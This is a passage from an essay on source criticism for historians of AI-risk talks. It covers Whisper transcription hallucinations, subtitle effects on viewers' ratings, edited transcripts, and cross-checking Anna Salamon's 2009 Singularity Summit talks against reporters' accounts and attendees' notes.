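A common remedy is to run a voice detector first and transcribe only the parts with speech. In another test by Barański and colleagues, again on speech with added sounds, Whisper alone had an error rate of 104.8 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because each invented word counts as an error, and a program can add any number of them. Adding a good voice detector reduced the rate to 8.0 per cent, and also removing repetitions and a list of known false phrases reduced it to 6.5 per cent.

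Both methods have drawbacks for a historian. The researchers cut out everything but the speech and joined it into one file, so the times in the transcript would no longer match the video. Anyone using those times to look for edits would have to convert them back. The phrase list leaves out "thank you", the most common hallucination, because people say it so often that deleting it everywhere would remove genuine thanks.

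Two projects from 2026 changed how Whisper itself works. Zolkepli first showed that an obvious fix, training Whisper on noise labelled as empty, fails because it makes the model less likely to produce text of any kind. An existing version trained this way produced words on only 16.7 per cent of clips of a quiet room, compared with 61.9 per cent for large-v3. But it also recovered only 41.1 per cent of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8 per cent for large-v3.

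Zolkepli therefore trained large-v3 on both noise and recordings of a synthetic voice speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model produced words on one of the 42 quiet-room clips, down from 26, and recovered 82.7 per cent of the spoken phrases. But on real recordings without speech, it still produced words 47.8 per cent of the time, which is about half the original rate but far too often to leave transcripts unchecked.

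Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, reduced hallucinations without retraining the model. They recorded the decoder's internal numbers when it invented text for a noise and when it correctly produced none, then calculated the typical difference between the two. Subtracting that difference while the model was running cut the average hallucination rate from 31.31 to 2.44 per cent. A more limited version, which acts only when Whisper already rates a clip as possibly free of speech, cut it to 3.74 per cent.

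The gentler version still rejected between 0.41 and 9.97 per cent of genuine speech clips in tests on audiobooks, depending on the model and the recordings. For a historian, this may be worse than invented text, because an invented "thanks for watching" looks odd enough to check, while nothing in the transcript shows that a sentence is missing. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping doubtful segments and flagging them for review, which suits historical work much better than deleting them.

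Published error rates can understate these failures, because the standard test recordings often contain little except speech. Zolkepli searched two collections that draw on YouTube. Detectable hallucinations occurred in 0.41 per cent of clips in the collection that had been cut to the spoken parts, and in 54.7 per cent of clips in the one that also included the audio between them. A program's score on speech-only recordings is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle the two minutes of chatter before a seminar starts.

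### Faulty subtitles and opinions of the speaker

Transcription errors can also affect people who watch a video with subtitles. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, took one-minute extracts from four TED-style talks by Indian entrepreneurs. They replaced each voice with a computer-generated one in either an American or an Indian accent, so the same man could appear with both. Each of 207 participants in the United States watched two extracts, one with accurate subtitles and one with faulty ones. The faulty subtitles came from Google Meet, whose average error rate of 31 per cent was the highest of seven services.

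Participants rated the speakers from 1 to 5. When the subtitles were faulty instead of accurate, the average fell from 3.98 to 3.48 for the Indian accent and from 3.88 to 3.43 for the American one. Faulty subtitles made speakers seem less clear and less knowledgeable, and lowered ratings of the content by about a third of a point. The accent made no detectable difference, but the experiment may have been too small to find one, and the "American" voices may not have sounded fully American.

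An earlier study found that subtitle errors did not affect people's opinions of speakers. Kadoma and colleagues think their experiment could detect the effect because they kept the speaker's appearance and delivery the same. Their design seems stronger, but the subtitles were much worse than those on a typical TED talk. Nobody knows how far a 5 per cent error rate would lower the ratings.

Historians sometimes use viewers' comments to judge how people received a warning about AI. Comments under a badly captioned lecture could be harsher partly because of the captions. Subtitles also make TED talks harder to compare with university recordings, since TED's are human-made and a university may rely on automatic ones. Bad captions could also affect the historian's own impression of how well a speaker argued, so it is sensible to turn automatic captions off before judging the argument.

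### Human transcripts are edited too

People who transcribe by hand make fewer strange mistakes but more deliberate changes. In *A Parallel Corpus of Translationese*, which describes texts collected for translation research, Rabinovich, Wintner and Lewinsohn (2015) point out that TED talks are subtitled rather than transcribed, so their words undergo "some editing and rephrasing". They also describe heavier editing in parliaments. Members of the European Parliament revise the text of their speeches before translators receive it, and researchers have found that the editors of British parliamentary records make the wording more formal. A choice between "could" and "might" in these records is therefore weak evidence of how politicians talked about AI.

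Wagner and colleagues compared transcripts of the same audio with and without hesitations and repetitions. The two versions differed by 3.7 per cent for TED talks and by 12.1 per cent for recorded meetings, where people stumble more because they haven't rehearsed. Both versions contained all the words of the intended message, so the differences came entirely from transcription style. A widely used research collection of TED transcripts mixes the two styles, keeping repeated words but leaving out fillers and words that the speaker broke off.

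Whisper was trained on both transcripts that keep hesitations and transcripts that leave them out, and it has no setting to choose between the two styles. It may keep an "um" in one sentence and drop it in the next. Someone who counted hesitations in Whisper transcripts to measure how sure speakers were about AI risk would partly be measuring the software's inconsistency.

Tidying transcripts can affect much larger studies. In *Computational Analysis of Speech Clarity Predicts Audience Engagement in TED Talks*, Segal, Lary and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the clarity of 1,239 talks released between 2006 and 2013, and a later sample from 2017 and 2019. They found that clarity rose over time and varied less from talk to talk. They sensibly used TED's human-edited transcripts, because the ratings depend on where sentences begin and end, and automatic captions often have poor punctuation.

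But subtitlers partly shaped some of those sentences. Segal and colleagues link the trend to TED's growing professionalism, including its coaching of speakers, and that is probably the main cause. If subtitlers also began to tidy the speech more heavily, though, the ratings would have risen even without any change in how people spoke. A researcher could test this by making new verbatim transcripts of a few talks from 2007 and 2019 and rating them. The same check would be worth making before concluding from subtitles that arguments about AI risk became clearer.

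The most drastic case is a talk by Nick Bostrom. In the comments under the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, a volunteer transcriber reported rewording it to "almost 1/3 of the length", because speech is not always the quickest way to convey information in writing. The list has only one talk by Bostrom, on AI and existential risks, from 2006. Cutting a text to a third deletes at least two thirds of its words, so the reworded version would have an error rate of at least 67 per cent as a transcript, though it could still be a fair summary of his case.

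The volunteer was open about shortening the talk and asked whether people wanted more texts like it. The text could mislead readers if somebody later files it under "transcripts" without that explanation. MIRI's list includes no transcript of Bostrom's talk, so the shortened text may never have appeared there. If it turns up elsewhere, a historian could use it to find the main steps of the argument, but not to quote Bostrom or judge how cautious he was. Someone who shortens a talk that much will probably cut repeated qualifications among the first things.

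### From transcripts to text collections

Transcripts often end up in larger collections, where the link to the recording is easy to lose. The Alignment Research Dataset, which Kirchner and colleagues assembled in 2022, stores its 457 audio transcripts alongside papers, forum posts and other texts. If those transcripts averaged 6,000 words, with one error in every ten, they would contain about 274,000 errors, but only about half a per cent of the dataset's roughly 53 million words would be wrong as a result. A user who checked a random sample of the dataset would mostly see written papers and could easily conclude that the text was accurate, so the transcripts need to be tested separately.

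The date a transcript was copied also matters. The volunteer who posted the first text of the Bankless question session later updated it with the corrections. Any collection that had already copied the page would keep the errors until someone refreshed the copy. Someone searching the collection years later might find a line no longer on the original page and wrongly suspect that Yudkowsky had asked for a change.

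Errors can also pass from one speech recognition program to another, because developers often save money by training new programs on text that Whisper produced. Zolkepli lists several examples, including Distil-Whisper and Granary, a collection in 25 languages that NVIDIA used to train Canary. The developers try to remove hallucinations from the text before training. Zolkepli argues that this leaves the new program with no examples of what to do when nobody is speaking, so it can still learn to make Whisper's errors.

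This weakens the check of running two programs on the same talk and trusting the words on which they agree. If both print "Boston" where the speaker said "Bostrom", the second may have learned the error from the first. Even unrelated programs tend to make more errors on the same recordings. Across the NPTEL lectures, the error rates of Whisper and YouTube had a correlation of 0.81. Disagreements still show the historian which few seconds to play, because at least one program must be wrong there. When an argument depends on a name or a "not", playing the passage is worthwhile even if the programs agree.

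## Checking a recording against programmes, notes and other copies

A historian can settle what is on a surviving recording by playing the doubtful passage. To find out whether an editor cut something, when the speaker gave the talk or how the audience reacted, the historian needs records that other people made at the time.

The 2009 Singularity Summit, held in New York on 3 and 4 October, is a good test of such records. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, gave the opening and closing talks. MIRI lists audio and a transcript for each, and several audience members wrote about the talks.

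The programme is the simplest record. *Conference sessions* (2009), a copy that somebody posted on a blog four days before the event, gives Salamon's opening talk half an hour, from 9.05 to 9.35 am, so anyone who finds a ten-minute video of it can suspect an extract. But a programme shows only what was planned, and Ray Kurzweil overran by 20 minutes on the first day, according to The New Atlantis, whose blog covered most of the sessions as they happened. Its reporter also saw a few people try and fail to start a standing ovation for Kurzweil, which an editor would probably cut and a camera pointing at the stage would miss anyway.

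### Salamon's closing talk

Salamon called her closing talk "How much it matters to know what matters: a back-of-the-envelope calculation". Ari Schulman, who reported on the conference for The New Atlantis, was skeptical of its ideas and had already published an essay titled "Why Minds Are Not Like Computers".

Schulman wrote that Salamon put the risk from AI at 7 per cent, adding "I guess she means a 7 percent chance of the world ending". He noted that about 7 billion lives were at stake and that she came up with "some dollar amount of increased value through life". The New Atlantis gives no other figures from the calculation.

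The recording includes the result Schulman missed. About twelve and a half minutes in, Salamon said that half a day of work would save something like 800 lives, then added, "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." A slide showed the same claim. Nobody could work this out from Schulman's account, because he recorded neither a cost nor a reduction in risk. If his guess about the 7 per cent was right, the expected loss was 0.07 × 7 billion, or 490 million lives. Eight lives per dollar would follow if about $61 million could remove the whole risk, or $6.1 million a tenth of it.

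He also left out how sure she was. Salamon told the audience, "Don't trust this calculation too much", because it contained many simplifications and estimates. She then said she had discussed it with a lot of people and that "the bargain seems robust", though it might be ten times smaller if AI developed gradually. A fair account needs both remarks, since a historian could quote only the first to show that she was careful, or only the second to show that she was overconfident.

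Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* is more favourable but reports the numbers no better. It praises the talk as "a very nice presentation" about how long to spend deciding what to think about, a problem the writer had worked on himself.

| | The New Atlantis | Foresight Institute | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 7 per cent, 7 billion lives, an unstated dollar amount | None | 800 lives per $100 or per half-day of work |
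| Her caution | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A warning not to trust the sum too much, then a claim that it seems robust |
| Her conclusion | Think hard about benefits and risks; fund AI research and the institute | Spend much more effort on AI and related technologies | A little money or time can do an unprecedented amount of good |

Both writers thought that Salamon wanted more spending on AI, and the Foresight author then argued for developing AI "as fast as possible". She had opened the conference by warning that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill everyone, so she most likely wanted more work on making AI safe. A reader with only the two reports could easily conclude that she had called for faster progress.

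In 2013 a critic's blog also garbled the result, crediting Salamon with the line "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". The arithmetic is correct, but the institute took that name only in 2013, so those can't have been her words in 2009. Readers also disagreed about whether she had meant gifts to the institute or any spending on the problem. Salamon replied in the discussion that her estimate was now lower, though still high, and that she would no longer call a particular calculation robust. Her comment is good evidence of what she thought by then, but it is no reason to soften an account of what she told the audience in 2009.

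### What the reporter's scepticism changed

Schulman's hostile remarks are mostly easy to separate from his reporting. For example, he asked in brackets whether Salamon thought she had invented utilitarianism, and the question is clearly his own. His "I guess" is even more useful because it shows exactly where he stopped understanding.

Schulman's scepticism distorted his account more through how much space he gave each point. Yudkowsky also spoke at the Summit, on why people misjudge the risk of extinction. Schulman summarised Yudkowsky's conclusion, that it is crazy to spend millions on football and so little on threats to human survival, in about 30 words, and used nearly four times as many to object to it. He did list five of the biases that Yudkowsky discussed, including people's difficulty in grasping scale and the fact that nobody can remember an extinction. A historian could use that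 list to check a transcript for missing passages.

Schulman opened his account by writing that Yudkowsky was "talking about how stupid people are", then corrected this to how irrational they are. A paper by the speaker can help test such a summary. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) begins with the idea that hardly anyone would prefer to destroy the world, which is kinder to people than Schulman's opening suggests. The paper can't prove what Yudkowsky said three years later, though, and a speaker may well be ruder on stage than in print.

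Schulman also found Yudkowsky condescending. One reader replied that he had heard this before but had never met Yudkowsky, and wrote, "now I believe it a little more". If that reader later told somebody that Yudkowsky was known to be condescending, he would be passing on Schulman's impression.

Schulman called the philosopher David Chalmers's talk, on whether the Singularity would happen, the best of the first day by far. That November, The New Atlantis (2009) recommended videos from the conference, but none of Salamon's or Yudkowsky's talks. Readers who watched only those videos would have seen much less about AI risk than the Summit's audience did.

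### Notes from the opening talk

Schulman had trouble setting up on the first morning, so he watched Salamon's opening talk but did not report on it live. The New Atlantis dismisses the talk in a few lines as a standard speech about promise and peril that focused more on the promise and gave the peril as "what if we all kill ourselves?"

Two audience members took notes that give a very different picture. Wood's *Shaping the intelligence explosion* (2009) summarizes the talk in about 350 words. Bryan Bishop (2009) posted around 3,000 words to an online group where attendees were exchanging notes. A half-hour talk at 150 words a minute is about 4,500 words long, so Bishop may have written down two thirds of it.

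Both men recorded the same four claims: that intelligence can transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill people and destroy almost everything they care about, and that a controlled one could save them. The danger in Salamon's talk came from machines rearranging the world to suit their own goals, which Schulman's joke about people killing themselves misses. The notes also preserve the steps of her argument. For example, she considered the hope that AI would keep people as trading partners and replied that an AI could probably build itself better ones.

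Notes have errors that a recording would not. Wood wrote that dung beetles think dung is "yukky", which spoils an example about how widely tastes differ between species. In Bishop's notes the beetles enjoy it, which must be right. But Bishop also wrote that Salamon thought it unlikely that a superintelligence would find a better use for people's atoms. She was arguing the opposite, so he must have left out a "not". The error is clear from Wood's summary, where he wrote that most rearrangements of the human environment would be fatal.

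Bishop probably typed as Salamon spoke. Fight Aging!'s *Transcripts From the 2009 Humanity+ Summit* (2009) describes him doing so at another conference two months later, and his spelling in October looks hurried. His notes on the fourth claim break into fragments near the end. Salamon may be partly responsible, because Khan complained in *Singularity Summit 2009*, his notes for *Discover* magazine, that she had rushed. The audio is therefore a better source for how she thought people could control an intelligence explosion.

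A later wiki copy of Bishop's notes, Salamon's *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, introduced another mistake. The notes begin with I. J. Good, the mathematician who came up with the idea of an intelligence explosion, but his name appears in the copy as "1. Good", most likely because the wiki software converted his initials to a list number. The wiki also files the page under Salamon's name, so a reader might think that she wrote the text.

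### Nine pages and six witnesses

Historians trust a detail more when two witnesses agree on it, but only if neither got it from the other. Suppose a note-taker has a 10 per cent chance of writing "would" when a speaker says "could", and the same chance of the reverse error. Two note-takers working separately are 81 times more likely to both write "would" if the speaker said "would" than if she said "could" (0.9 × 0.9 against 0.1 × 0.1). If one copied the word from the other, the ratio is only 9, the same as for a single note-taker.

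At least nine web pages describe Salamon's opening talk, but their accounts seem to come from only six people who were there. The wiki page copies Bishop's notes. *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) reprints Ronald Bailey's report for *Reason* magazine, and *Singularity Summit 2009*, on another personal site, combines the programme with press reports published elsewhere. That leaves Bishop, Wood, Schulman, Khan, Bailey and the reporter for *Popular Science*.

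Even those six are not fully independent. Khan had talked to Salamon before and knew her institute's general position, so he could have filled gaps from memory. According to The New Atlantis, Schulman recommended the *Popular Science* account of the talks he hadn't covered at the end of the first day. If he wrote about Salamon's opening again after that, he may have drawn on that account as well as his own memory. The two reporters had reacted differently at first. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) says the speakers gave its reporter "plenty of reasons to worry".

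Posting times can rule out some copying. Bishop posted his notes at 4.29 pm New York time. Wood's summary is stamped 2.38 pm, so he can't have used Bishop's notes. Wood is British, and if his blog ran on London time, he posted at 9.38 am New York time, three minutes after the talk was due to end.

Wood and Bishop nevertheless share a source. Both have the exact sentence "Humans are the stupidest a system could be, and still be generally intelligent", with the same credit to Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute. Two people typing fast would hardly have caught a spoken sentence so exactly, so Salamon probably showed it on a slide. Her four claims were probably on a slide too, since their wording also matches. Both list the third with "would kill us", but Bishop's notes on Salamon's discussion of that claim have "could kill us". Salamon may have softened the claim as she spoke, or Bishop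 may have mistyped. For anyone studying how confident she was, the verb is worth checking in the audio.

Differences between witnesses can also be harmless. Bishop reports that Salamon compared controlling an intelligence explosion to controlling an atomic bomb as it goes off, while Reason reports an image of putting a leash on one. She could have used both, or the leash could have been a picture on a slide, but both writers recorded her point that it would be too late to take control once the explosion had begun.

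A shared mistake can show that one account copied another, even when times can't. *Machine Intelligence* (Myers, 2009), a *Forbes* article, gives the conference venue as the "92nd Street YMCA". It was actually the 92nd Street Y, a Jewish cultural centre unconnected with the YMCA. A later writer who repeats the error probably took it from *Forbes*, and may have taken other details too.

### Records that nobody meant to keep

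Everyone who wrote about Salamon's talks chose what to write down, but some records survive without anyone having selected them. For example, SAILDART is a digital archive made from the backup tapes of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, one of the leading centres of early AI research. Volynskaya (2024), in *Collective Memory Through Computer Memories*, describes its preservation as somewhat serendipitous. The laboratory made the tapes in case its computers failed, and they hold nearly everything on those computers between 1972 and 1990.

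Backups give historians of AI risk some protection against records being selected in hindsight. A researcher who gives papers to a library may leave out an embarrassing forecast, but a backup program copies everything. If somebody at Stanford typed up a talk about dangerous machines in 1975, the text could have survived even if its author later thought it foolish. A saved announcement could also reveal a talk that appears on no other list.

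The tapes also have gaps. They can't hold what people said but didn't type, or what they wrote only on paper. They start in 1972 and cover one laboratory, whose members may have cared about different questions from researchers elsewhere. They also hold only files that existed when a backup ran. On a hypothetical weekly schedule, a draft deleted after two days would have had about a 29 per cent chance of reaching a tape. Short-lived files would therefore be scarcer in the archive than they were on the computers.

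Volynskaya examines how selection and appraisal shaped the SAILDART archive, so historians shouldn't treat it as an untouched record of laboratory life. She also proposes using modern AI to interpret it. That may be the only practical way to read so much material, but if the program overlooked a memo about risk, historians would miss it too, so they need to check the results against a sample that somebody has read.

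The group where Bishop posted his notes has some of the same virtues, because its members wanted to follow up the talks, not write a historical record. Just after one talk, a member posting as Jata explained that they hadn't thought of sharing notes until near its end. The notes are therefore fuller towards the end, and Jata missed most of Salamon's talk.

### Judging an unofficial copy

Sometimes the only video of a talk is one that a stranger uploaded. A researcher first needs to find out who posted it and where they got it. Someone who filmed the talk can usually describe the event or produce other footage from it, but an account that reposts popular videos can't, and its version may have been copied several times.

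The next step is to find the earliest date on which the copy can be shown to have existed. A saved web page or an old forum comment may establish this, but an old address doesn't guarantee an old file, because Vimeo lets owners replace the video behind an address and YouTube lets them trim one. A comment that gives a timestamp is more helpful. For example, the discussion of Salamon's closing talk gives 12:31 as the time of her 800-lives remark. If the remark comes at 11:50 in another copy, either somebody has removed 41 seconds before it or that copy starts later.

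A copy much shorter than the programme slot may have been cut. The background noise of a hall normally continues through a change of camera, so if the hum or echo changes abruptly when the picture does, there is probably a cut at that point. Continuous sound is weaker evidence that nothing was removed, since an editor can smooth the sound across a join.

Photographs are a good check on where and when a video was filmed. Schulman's picture of the Summit's last panel shows, from left to right, Aubrey de Grey, Yudkowsky, Peter Thiel and Vassar, according to the caption in The New Atlantis. A video with the order reversed is probably a mirror image, which some uploaders make to avoid copyright filters. An order that is neither the same nor reversed would suggest a different event. The seating can also help a transcriber work out which man is speaking.

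None of these checks proves that the speaker said every word in the recording. Software can now imitate a voice and match the lips to it, as in TED's dubbed talks. The same methods could change one sentence in a genuine recording of an AI researcher and leave the hall, the clothes and the running time as they should be.

Tracing a file back to a date or a person is a safer way to detect a fake than looking for odd mouth movements, which become rarer as software improves. No software in 2009 could have produced a convincing half-hour fake of Salamon, so a file that demonstrably dates from that year is very unlikely to be fake. For a recent talk, the historian should look for the disputed sentence in a second recording or in notes from somebody who was present. A match with private notes is better evidence than a match with a published script, because a forger could have worked from the script.

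The speaker's own reaction may settle whether they made a recorded remark. Eric Schmidt's email regretting his remark about Google is stronger proof that he made it than any copy of the Stanford video. A denial proves less, because people can now easily disown an embarrassing recording.

### A procedure and a model citation

The amount of checking should depend on the claim. To show that Salamon discussed an intelligence explosion in 2009, the programme and one set of notes are enough. To quote her on how likely it was to kill people, a historian should go through all of these steps:

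1. Find the talk in a programme and note its date, title and time slot.
2. List every copy of the recording and work out which came first.
3. Compare the length, opening and ending with the programme and with any notes.
4. Collect written accounts, and set aside any whose author relied on another.
5. Play each passage to be quoted, with a minute on either side.
6. Save a copy of the recording and the page, and write down what remains uncertain.

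A transcript needs its own record of who made it and from what recording. *Q&A* (Kahneman, 2012), a transcript from the last Singularity Summit, is a good model because it names its two transcribers, Ethan Dickinson and Jeremy Miller, and links to the video. But the page carries a notice that it updates automatically every five minutes, so its text could change after somebody has quoted it. Recording the date of access is therefore important, but saving a copy is more important.

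A citation should let a reader find the same version and see how far the historian checked it. For the imaginary computer scientist who spoke in 2015 and whose video appeared in 2017, it might look like this, with every detail invented:

> J. Example, "Open Problems in Machine Learning", conference talk, 12 May 2015. **Version:** organizer's edited video, 38 min 10 s, without audience questions, under the title "Will AI End Humanity?" **Host:** YouTube, conference channel. **Upload date:** 3 March 2017. **Access date:** 5 December 2026. **Archive copy:** Wayback Machine, 9 June 2018, page only; the author holds the video file. **Transcript source:** Whisper large-v3, corrected by the author against the audio from 21:00 to 24:30.
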